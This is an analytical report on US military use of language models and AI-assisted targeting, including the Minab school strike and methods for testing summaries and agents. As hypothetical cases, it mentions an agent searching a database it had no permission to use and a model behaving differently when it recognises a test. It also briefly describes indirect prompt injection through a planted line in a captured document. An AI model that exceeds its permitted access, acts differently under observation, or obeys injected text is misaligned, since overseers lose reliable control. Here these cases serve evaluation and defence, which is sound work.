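The best-documented American service is the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had more than one million users by February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Accounts differ on when the next models joined. MeriTalk reported in February that xAI's Grok had already joined, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) dates the official announcement of both Grok and ChatGPT to 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months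 of security testing. Security testing normally looks for ways to steal data or break into a system, so a model can pass it and still write inaccurate summaries.

Officials have described many uses for language models. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out tasks. Some search American law and others give guidance on the law of armed conflict. By July there were more than 100,000 custom agents, according to ExecutiveGov. GenAI.mil also took over the department's policy search tool in June, as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had announced (CDAO, 2026). Hale (2026) describes another use in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

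*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the latest usage figure, from September. The figure indicates how widely an error could spread, but not how often the models are right. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some officials doubted the early results, partly because of hallucinations (plausible but false statements). To reduce them, GenAI.mil bases Gemini's answers on stored Google search results, but some service members worried that these results would be unreliable. A model that relies on web pages will probably invent less, but it can repeat the pages' mistakes.

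Less is known about language models inside the Maven Smart System. Stanley's testimony says the platform has more than 50,000 users but names no language model in it. The defence website War on the Rocks states that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes a smaller role, in which Claude appears to be an added interface that coordinates Maven's other modules and does not recommend targets directly. It also says Maven's main functions are older than any language model.

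Neither account is official. Even the smaller role could affect a target list. If Claude collected results from five databases and left out those from one, the people using the list might not notice. The model in use may also have changed since. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most classified networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks.

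The Pentagon confirmed a third use, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026 in an announcement titled *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". According to the announcement, the system does not select or strike targets autonomously, and it builds on technology from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra.

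In January, the Pentagon's AI strategy described the project as "development and experimentation", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). By June, the department planned to start with military decision-making and predictive targeting, MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports. The department promises rigorous testing in its announcement but does not describe the tests, and no results appear to be public.

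### A faulty summary and its sources

Fluent writing hides errors because a false sentence can be as clear and grammatical as a true one. In this invented example, an analyst asks a model to summarise five reports about a brigade's fuel trucks:

| Report | Date and origin | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March, informant | A depot worker's cousin says the 12th Brigade may move fuel trucks to Karsk this week. |
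| B | 4 March, allied service | A relative of a worker at the same depot says the 12th Brigade may send fuel trucks to Karsk. |
| C | 5 March, satellite image | Fourteen fuel trucks are at the depot, which the 12th and 15th Brigades share. |
| D | 5 March, intercepted call | An engineer says the Karsk bridge is not yet safe for heavy vehicles. |
| E | 6 March, intercepted call | The 12th Brigade's supply officer tells the truck drivers to unload and go on leave. |

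The model writes:

> Two sources report that the 12th Brigade is likely to move its 14 fuel trucks to Karsk this week in preparation for an attack. The Karsk bridge is now safe for heavy vehicles.

These two sentences contain six errors:

| Faulty summary | Reports | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Two sources" | A and B may both come from the same cousin | One source counted twice |
| "is likely to move" | The brigade "may" move the trucks | Possible turned into likely |
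| "its 14 fuel trucks" | Two brigades share the depot | Merged sources |
| "in preparation for an attack" | No report mentions an attack | Invented claim |
| "now safe" | "not yet safe" | Lost negation |
| No mention of the drivers' leave | The drivers are to unload and go on leave | Omitted report |

A better summary would be:

> If the 12th Brigade was planning to move fuel trucks to Karsk, it may have dropped the plan. On 6 March the brigade's supply officer told the drivers to unload and go on leave (E). Two earlier reports said the brigade might move trucks there this week, but both may come from the same depot worker's relative (A, B). On 5 March the Karsk bridge was not yet safe for heavy vehicles (D). Fourteen fuel trucks were at the depot that day, but two brigades share the depot (C).

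The corrected version is more than twice as long. A strict word limit can therefore make errors more likely, because words such as "may" and notes on a report's source are easy to cut.

Anyone who opens the bridge report will see the lost negation. The double counting is harder to spot because both reports do mention the move, so a checker has to compare their origins. The omission leaves no sentence in the summary to check, and it is the worst of the three errors because the drivers' leave reverses the conclusion.

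Military abbreviations can mislead people, and could also mislead a language model that lacks the context. In July 2026 a Pentagon photograph showed an officer asking GenAI.mil to help make an agent that would create a "WAR". Some people online wondered whether he meant a real war, but the abbreviation stood for Weekly Action Report, according to *Гаф или реална заплаха* on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

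Errors can also begin when the supplier updates the model. Suppose the old version kept "may" in its summaries, and the new one tends to change it to "likely". A commander who compares summaries from before and after the update will see a growing threat, although only the model has changed. War on the Rocks notes that the leading models change every few months, and the Pentagon's strategy requires adopting them within 30 days of release. Each summary should therefore list the exact model version that wrote it, and testers should run a regression test before each switch.

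### Small error rates in long briefs

A model can get nearly every claim right and still produce many faulty briefs. Suppose a brief contains 40 claims, and the reports support each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that a brief contains at least one unsupported claim is

1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.55

so about 55% of briefs would have one or more. The average is 0.8 unsupported claims per brief, and an office that receives ten briefs a day would get about eight such claims. For 95% of briefs to be free of them, the reports would have to support about 99.87% of claims, which allows one error in roughly 780.

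In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. If a model misidentifies the brigade that a set of reports describes, it may get many claims wrong in one brief and none in the next. With the same average of 0.8 errors per brief, one brief in ten might contain eight errors and the other nine none. Fewer briefs would contain errors, but those that did could be badly misleading.

An unsupported claim can still be true. The 12th Brigade might own all 14 trucks, even though no report establishes this. The calculation also doesn't count omissions, so a brief with 40 supported claims can still leave out the most important fact.

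Errors also accumulate when models summarise other summaries. If each round has a 98% chance of preserving a claim correctly, about 94% of claims survive three rounds. Someone who checks the final summary only against the previous one may miss errors introduced earlier, so checkers need links to the original reports.

### The HalluLens figures

Published benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are little help in estimating how many claims in an intelligence summary are unsupported. An article in War on the Rocks cites results from one of them, *HalluLens*, in which frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual queries and invent answers about nonexistent entities up to 94% of the time. The article does not name the models at either end of these ranges. *HalluLens* appeared in April 2025, so its original results do not cover models released since then. No *HalluLens*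 scores for the models on GenAI.mil in autumn 2026 appear to be public.

The benchmark also tests a different task from summarising intelligence. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), which reused it to test another type of language model, describes its three parts. One has 5,000 short questions that a model must answer from memory. Another has 250 open-ended prompts based on Wikipedia pages. The last uses questions about things that do not exist to test whether the model treats them as real.

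The memory test requires a model to answer without a source, whereas a model that summarises reports has their text to work from. The share of wrong claims in a summary could therefore be much lower than the 27% hallucination rate in the memory test. The test also does not measure whether a model would omit the drivers' leave, count the cousin twice or drop the word "not" from the bridge report.

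The figures are more relevant when someone asks GenAI.mil a factual question without attaching documents. Even then, the stored search results may change the error rate, so testers would have to measure the whole service, not just the model.

### Testing a summary against its sources

To measure unsupported claims, testers can divide a summary into single claims and check whether the original reports support, contradict or do not mention each one. In the Karsk summary, the statement about the bridge contradicts its source, and no report mentions an attack. Testers should treat "likely" as a claim of its own, and check whether reports that the summary presents as separate sources share an origin.

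At two minutes a claim, a person needs 80 minutes to check a brief with 40 claims, so developers often use another language model instead. *HalluLens* used models from Meta's Llama family as judges, while *Lost in Diffusion* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their scores are hard to compare directly.

A model used as a judge can also make errors. If it flags only half of all unsupported claims and raises no false alarms, a true rate of 4% will be measured as 2%. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on models that judge AI agents. On one expert-labelled benchmark, no judge did well on every type of task. In other work, verdicts changed when researchers reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. Richard and colleagues consider such judges more suitable for exploration and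 triage than for certifying a system. Testers could use a judge to choose which claims people examine first, and have people check a random sample of the rest.

Tracing claims cannot reveal omissions, so testers also need to plant a decisive report among ordinary ones. For the Karsk example, they would prepare two sets of reports, identical except that only one includes the call about the drivers' leave. If the model predicts the move with equal confidence both times, it has missed the decisive report. The test works even when nobody knows what the brigade did.

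Suppose testers plant one decisive report in each of 100 sets, and the model's summaries omit eight of them. The estimated omission rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The sets should be as large as those in real work, because a model that summarises five reports well may leave out a decisive one when given 500. The planted report should also have the same format and dull language as the others, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

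Another easy check is to reorder the reports. The conclusion should stay the same, because the order in which the model receives the reports does not change the facts. But research that Richard and colleagues cite has found that a language model can give different answers to the same input, even with settings that users expect to produce identical results, so testers have to repeat each order several times. Suppose the call about leave appears in 19 of 20 summaries when it comes last, but in only 11 of 20 when it comes in the middle. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and analysts would know that the model tends to overlook the middle of a long set.

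Testers can also reword the source report, replacing "not yet safe" with "still unsafe", and see whether the model describes the bridge differently. A stable answer is not necessarily correct, because the model may omit the negation from every summary.

Testers should also ask questions that the reports do not answer. None of the five reports identifies who ordered the move to Karsk, so a model that names an officer has made up the answer. Half the questions should have answers in the reports, or a model that always replied "not stated" would get full marks. Plausible questions about real units are probably harder than questions about imaginary ones, because the model may have learned a real commander's name in training and give it as the answer.

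A language model receives reports and instructions in the same form, so it may obey a sentence in a document it was only supposed to summarise, a problem called indirect prompt injection. An enemy who expected a document to be captured could hide a line in it telling any AI system to leave out references to a bridge. This needs a separate test, which can compare summaries of the same reports with and without such lines.

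### Analysts with and without the tool

A model's good test score does not show that it helps analysts. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that tests must include the people who will use a system. The US government commonly rates new technology on a nine-level scale of readiness. They object that this scale does not explicitly cover data quality or users' trust. They add that a system can reach level seven (a prototype in its operational environment) and still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

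To test a model's summaries, an army could give the same sets of reports to two randomly chosen groups of analysts. One group reads the originals, while the other gets the model's summaries and can open the originals. Both have the same deadline. Testers then record which decisive facts each analyst found, how certain their conclusions were and how long they took.

Suppose analysts without the tool find the decisive fact 80% of the time. Analysts with the tool find it 90% of the time when the summary contains it, but only 30% of the time when the summary leaves it out. If the model omits the fact from 8% of summaries, analysts with the tool will find it

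0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.30 ≈ 85%

of the time. The tool helps them even though it sometimes misleads them, and it would stop helping only if the omission rate rose above about 17%. Testers have to include enough faulty summaries on purpose to measure the 30%, because 100 ordinary sets would contain only about eight.

The advantage can disappear when several analysts depend on one summary. If three people read the original reports independently, the chance that all three miss the fact is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. If all three use the same summary, the chance is about 2.8%, because one omission can cause them all to miss it. The group is then more than three times as likely to miss the fact, even though each analyst does better with the tool. An office could reduce this risk by having at least one person read the originals without seeing the summary.

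### Agents that act over many steps

Besides summarising the reports it receives, an agent may decide which databases to search, call other software, save notes for later and pass tasks to other agents. Testers must therefore judge the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer. For example, a test that scored only the answer would miss an agent that reached the right conclusion after searching a database it had no permission to use.

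Richard and colleagues examined whether existing tests can justify confidence in such agents when they are used for command and control, the work of directing military forces. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

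One assumption is that testers can specify the inputs in advance. In one of the study's invented scenarios, an agent tracks the ships in an area and chooses which sensors to query based on where it identifies gaps in its information. If it wrongly classes part of the area as well covered, it may never check there, and a ship could be missing from its picture without any sign of a fault.

An agent with memory can change by itself, but testers also assume that their evidence remains valid until somebody changes the system. In the same scenario, the agent passes its notes from one watch to the next without separating what the sensors observed from what it inferred, so the relieving officer cannot tell the two apart. The software still has the same version number, so nothing prompts a new test.

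A further assumption is that testing the parts reveals a lot about the whole, but parts that work separately can fail together. Suppose one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound, but if they assume different dates, the combined plan will fail. Models can also be less safe in combination. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that had each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked separately.

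The study concludes that published methods cannot support a broad claim that an agent system is reliable in command and control. They could support narrower claims, provided that the methods mature:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one defined role in stated conditions | Tests on a sample of scenarios from those conditions | An enemy can create conditions outside the stated ones |
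| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Review of every recorded step | Labelling the steps takes a lot of work |
| Software checks the most serious actions against fixed rules before they happen | Attempts to make the agent break the rules | Commanders' goals are often too vague to turn into exact rules |
| Results vary between runs only within a measured range | Repeated runs with the same model, tools and starting memory | A good average can hide severe failures in particular cases |

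Testers need to measure the variation between runs early, because without it they cannot tell an improvement from luck. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. One successful demonstration of Agent Network would therefore be weak evidence that it works.

Small error rates add up for agents as they do for claims in a brief. If an agent takes 40 steps and gets each one right with probability 0.98, it will get all 40 right about 45% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is even less realistic for agents than for claims because each step uses the results of earlier ones. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, or a later agent may catch it. The study reports that the outcome depends more on how the agents are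 connected than on the mistake itself.

Testers can study how errors spread between agents by planting known ones in their messages, a method engineers call fault injection. They might change "not yet safe" to "safe" in one agent's message and record how far the error spreads. An error can seem more credible each time another agent repeats it, so testers should also record whether later messages still include the original source and any doubts about it. A published list of 14 common failures in multi-agent systems could help them choose which errors to plant.

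Some evidence about a system can come only from using it. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, with its original memory, and giving it a sample of the inputs that the working system receives. If their conclusions begin to differ, the working copy's accumulated memory may have changed its behaviour. An analyst would still need to check which copy was right, because the working copy's memory may contain accurate information that the frozen copy lacks.

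These conclusions come from a document review that included no experiments on military agents. Classified programmes may have better methods, and many of the newer methods in the study have not been peer reviewed. Richard and colleagues also leave open how to test whether officers can supervise agents effectively. Effective supervision depends on how much officers understand, how many agents they have to watch and how long they have to intervene. The Pentagon's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders remain in charge of every decision, and they will have to exercise that control over options that arrive within seconds.

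## The Minab school strike: an outdated record in an AI-assisted targeting process

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Commanders had the final say in this case too. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base, and the main American target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

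The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in the investigation. It appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Many other articles summarise Bloomberg's findings, so their agreement confirms little. CNN, the Associated Press (AP) and the New York Times did their own reporting, but they too relied largely on unnamed officials.

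### How the record went out of date

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base in a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that walls had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. The work appears to have ended by 2017, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, and a commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and a label on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* on the Slovenian site 24ur.

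In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. Summaries of Bloomberg's investigation mention changes at the site, whereas a US official told the AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*). The wording could matter for preventing a repeat, because software can easily search old notes for the word "school", but recognising "new wall and second gate" as a reason to reconsider a target would take more judgement.

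The formula for how long an error lasts, 1 / (r × p), gives the wait until somebody discovers it. Here somebody did discover the error and it lasted another seven years. The formula therefore needs a third number, q, the chance that a discovery leads to a corrected record:

expected wait for correction = 1 / (r × p × q) months

Suppose staff open a record once a month and compare it with new evidence one time in ten. They will discover an error after ten months on average. If only one discovery in five reaches the database, a correction will take 50 months on average. If the analyst's tool has no link to the database and nobody copies the note by hand, no discoveries reach the database (q is zero), and more frequent checks will not help.

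The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to explain, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the painted playground. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the sources may have meant that nothing in it identified the building as a school. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared old and current images, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

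### The strike and the death toll

The 28th was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. At about 9:40 a.m. staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when the missiles struck. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles. The AP could not verify how many weapons hit the school, but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

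The most careful count comes from Airwars, a London research group that spent months identifying victims from public sources. It has names for 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff members. Other figures are less well documented, including early ones in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* and Iranian ones in Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*.

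| Who gives the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars, in the AP's reconstruction | 157 to 168 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Iranian authorities, in Tehran Times | 156 or more |
| Iranian state media, according to the AP | 168 |
| Iranian state media, according to The New Arab | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| The Intercept, March 2026 | At least 175 |

The New Arab's figures add up to 182, but they may treat a total of 168 as the number of children. American reports that did not count victims by name also vary. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165 deaths, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives more than 170.

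As far as anyone has reported, the missiles worked properly. Within a week the military completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which check basic facts such as whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target. A missile that destroys the building named in the record passes that check whatever the building is. Analysts normally examine all the available intelligence in the third stage. Military leaders had not ordered that stage by early July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises a CNN report. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation.

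The deaths of so many children made this error impossible to overlook. If the building had become an empty warehouse, the strike would probably have counted as a success. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and there is no public count of how many of the other targets had outdated records.

### The databases, Maven and target vetting

The authoritative target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it and is responsible for its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the switch is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that GAO, the congressional auditor that investigated the Dhahran failure, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have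 never been connected to MIDB. Old data was a problem in earlier wars too, including in Syria in the mid-2010s, where some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

MIDB records what each site is. Staff plan strikes in the Maven Smart System, which can draw on more than 150 data sources, according to the Slovenian article. Before the campaign, staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with many other potential targets. Maven could therefore display the site quickly and clearly with an IRGC label that had been wrong for years.

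The proposed target then went to intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, according to The New Indian Express. Confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. Five reviews would be strong protection if the reviewers worked from different evidence. If each group independently noticed half of all outdated records, only about 3% of those records would pass all five reviews (0.5<sup>5</sup>). If all five groups relied on the same old image, they would tend to miss the same errors, and up to half of the outdated records could pass.

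American doctrine also has an optional process called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, reviewed targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process for those targets.

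Planners could also have compared the target list with the Pentagon's no-strike list, which records protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that colleagues knew the no-strike list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff. The school may therefore have been missing from the no-strike list as well as wrongly included on the target list, although no public account confirms that it was missing.

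### What the officials described

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed an accumulation of small decisions. They cited a shortage of time as well as the outdated record. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and talks with Iran collapsed shortly before it, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

Staff cuts made this harder. CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of the team reviewed the Minab site. If planners had three days, one person working 12 hours a day could have spent about two minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and ten people could have spent about 22 minutes. Finding a set of coordinates on a map takes about a minute, so even one person assigned to the task would have had time to notice a school labelled on Google Maps. The military could use an offline copy of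 the map, since typing 1,000 targets into a public website before a surprise attack would be reckless.

Some CENTCOM staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. It is not clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

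After the strike, Palantir reportedly built new functions for Maven. A source told Bloomberg that the functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target, search for grounds to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that the check was technically possible, but it is consistent with the company's denial, because a supplier can add a feature its contract never required.

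Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". The sources said this decision contributed directly to the strike.

The two reports could both be true, even though one describes staff waiting for a warning that never came and the other describes their superiors ignoring warnings. Different people may have used different programs. The warnings may have appeared in a platform that planners didn't use, which would mean the programs lacked a connection. If the warnings instead reached the people who approved targets, the programs worked, and the approval process let officials proceed anyway. None of the public accounts makes clear which happened.

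### What is known about the part played by AI

Public reporting does not show that a model chose the school or misread an image of it. The IRGC label was years older than the AI system that displayed it. The case also provides no evidence about detector accuracy, because no account describes a detector classifying the building as military.

It is harder to establish what AI did with the record. Klare cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Accounts of Claude's role conflict here too. The Decoder reports that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. Software may have moved the school up or down a list that already contained it. Unless the Pentagon releases the logs, outsiders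 cannot tell whether any such change affected the decision.

### A failure of command or an untested system

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that the main fault lay in how the Pentagon selects targets. Similar mistakes predate the current technology. An American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and a different American strike killed ten civilians in 2021. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, and then eliminated their positions.

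Several people with targeting experience also blame the command. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts. Bryant told The Intercept that using old imagery is common but is only a starting point. He said targeting staff should then corroborate it with other intelligence and examine the site as close to the time of the strike as possible.

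The other explanation is that nobody had tested the databases, the software and the reviewers together. Each part may have met its own specification. The analyst's tool stored the note, MIDB returned its record, Maven displayed it and the reviewers examined what they received. A test of Maven alone could have confirmed that it retrieved the right record for the coordinates without revealing that the information in the record was wrong. The best evidence for this explanation is that CENTCOM staff and Palantir disagreed about whose job it was to find outdated intelligence. A joint test would probably have exposed that disagreement. No public account describes such a test before the war, although a classified one may exist.

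The two explanations overlap, since the command decides whether to hold a test. The failure-of-command explanation is stronger if CNN's sources are right, because officials who bypass a warning in wartime might also have ignored a bad test result. But replacing those officials would not connect the analyst's tool to MIDB. A careful commander who trusted five reviews could have made the same mistake if all five reviews used the old record.

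An exercise could help separate the causes. Suppose four comparable teams each process 1,000 targets, including 60 records that testers know are outdated. Two teams have three days and two have three weeks, and one team in each pair must use target vetting. If both teams without vetting miss about 40 outdated records, lack of time is not the main problem. If the one with three days misses 40 and the one with three weeks misses only five, the compressed schedule probably is. Testers should repeat the exercise with other teams, because one unusually careful officer could change the result.

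### Testing the whole process with outdated records

Testers should run such exercises on a separate copy of the databases, because a planted record in the live system could lead to a real strike. They need sites whose current use they can establish independently, for example former barracks in their own or an allied country. The outdated records should differ in where the correct information can be found:

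| Planted error | Where the correct information is | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| A former barracks is now a clinic | A note in a separate intelligence tool | Whether notes reach the target database |
| One building on an active base is now a school | A recent satellite image | Whether reviewers look at single buildings |
| A headquarters has moved across the road | A newer report from an informant | How staff resolve conflicting sources |
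| A protected site is on the target list | The no-strike list | Whether anyone compares the lists |
| The evidence is older than the limit | The date of the image | Whether a warning stops the target |

The second row is closest to the Minab case. A label for a whole compound can be right for most of its buildings but wrong for one. Some of the school's pupils were children of officers at the base next door, so signs of contact between the two sites could have seemed to confirm the label.

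The reviewers should work to a realistic deadline and not know which 60 of the 1,000 records are outdated. Testers then record the stage, if any, at which the team rejects each outdated record. If the lawyers approve all 60, their approval does not protect against a misidentified building, however well they assess the legal questions. The other 940 records should be accurate, and testers should count how many of them the team rejects.

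If testers plant 60 outdated records and none passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, a real campaign with 20 outdated records would have about one approved strike on the wrong building. To lower the upper limit to about 1%, testers need to plant 300 outdated records and have none pass.

### Limits on the age of evidence

A limit on data age is a simple protection, but it works only if the software uses the right date. Staff had reviewed the Minab site several times. If each review had updated a "last checked" field, the record would have looked recent even though its label came from much older evidence. The limit should apply to the date of the latest observation that established the building's use. Testers can plant a record with an old image and a review date of yesterday, and see whether the software accepts it.

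To choose a limit, planners need an estimate of how often sites change. If the rate is h per year and the evidence is a years old, the chance that a site has changed is

1 − e<sup>−ha</sup>

With a rate of 2% a year, 1,000 targets would include roughly these numbers of changed sites:

| Age of the evidence | Chance of a change | Changed sites among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.16% | 2 |
| 1 year | 2% | 20 |
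| 3 years | 6% | 58 |
| 7 years | 13% | 131 |

The 2% is invented, but an army could estimate the real rate by checking a random sample of old records against new images of the sites. Not every change turns a military building into a civilian one. The limit should also be stricter for sites like an office on the edge of a base, which is much more likely to become a school than a missile silo is.

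A recent image helps only if someone compares it with an older one. If the image used for Minab did date from 2019, a reviewer could have noticed the new walls by comparing it with the 2013 image. The exercise should therefore include records whose new images show a change, and measure how often reviewers notice it.

### Comparisons between databases

Testers can find missing connections by entering a dated test note, such as "this building is now a clinic", in every intelligence tool and measuring how long each note takes to appear beside the target record. A delay of an hour may be acceptable. If a note hasn't arrived after a week, someone should find out whether the connection is slow or doesn't exist. This test costs very little and doesn't require AI or an enemy, and it could have exposed the gap between the analyst's tool and MIDB in 2019.

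Comparing the real databases would reveal more than the exercise with planted records. The exercise can show that the process lets outdated records through, but only a search of the real target list could have found the school in Minab. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review.

Such a search would produce many false alarms, because military and civilian buildings often stand close together. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 targets for having a school, clinic or mosque on the site or next to it, and 16 of the 20 outdated records are among them. Only 16% of the flagged records are outdated, but at 20 minutes each, people can examine all 100 in about 33 hours. The search still misses four outdated records, perhaps because no public map shows the new use. An enemy could also add a false school to a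 public map to protect a headquarters, so people should examine flagged targets more closely, not remove them from the list automatically.

### Warnings that stop a target

If CNN's account is right, the software would have passed a test that only checked whether it displayed warnings. Testers have to try to continue after the warning appears. From every type of user account, they should try to approve the target, export the list to another program and assign a weapon. The software passes only if the target stays blocked until someone has supplied new evidence or a named officer has recorded a reason for the exception.

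The number of warnings also matters. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have old evidence and each takes half an hour to re-verify, for a total of 300 hours. Ten people working 12 hours a day could finish in two and a half days, but one person would need 25. A commander with only one person to do the work and a deadline of three days will be strongly tempted to dismiss all 600 warnings at once. An exercise with only five warnings would not reveal this temptation.

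Commanders can hold back a strike on one target without stopping the campaign. In this example, they could first strike the 400 targets that have recent evidence, then add others as staff re-verified them. They would lose some surprise, and mobile targets might escape, but a building that has stood since 2013 will usually still be there the next day.

Palantir's new functions need the same kind of test, and no results for them appear to be public. The regression test for every later version of Maven should include the Minab record as it stood on 27 February 2026, but testers also need outdated records that Palantir has never seen.

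They should also test the functions together with the staff, who may check less once they know that software is checking too. Suppose staff used to catch 90% of outdated records, and the new functions catch 80%. If both work independently, 2% of outdated records get through. If the staff stop checking, 20% get through, which is twice as many as before Palantir added the functions.

### The unpublished report and Congress

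The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM. The investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to CNN, but an official said the mistakes went back years and needed further examination. CNN's sources added that only a few officers could see the interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes might have learned from them. After a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month.

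In June, senators added a provision to their version of the annual defence policy bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the department released the information (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). Lawmakers again demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said that month that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

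By mid-October, officials described the report as nearly complete, but Hegseth's advisers had told some staff that it would not be published until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian outlet 72news, drawing partly on The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December.

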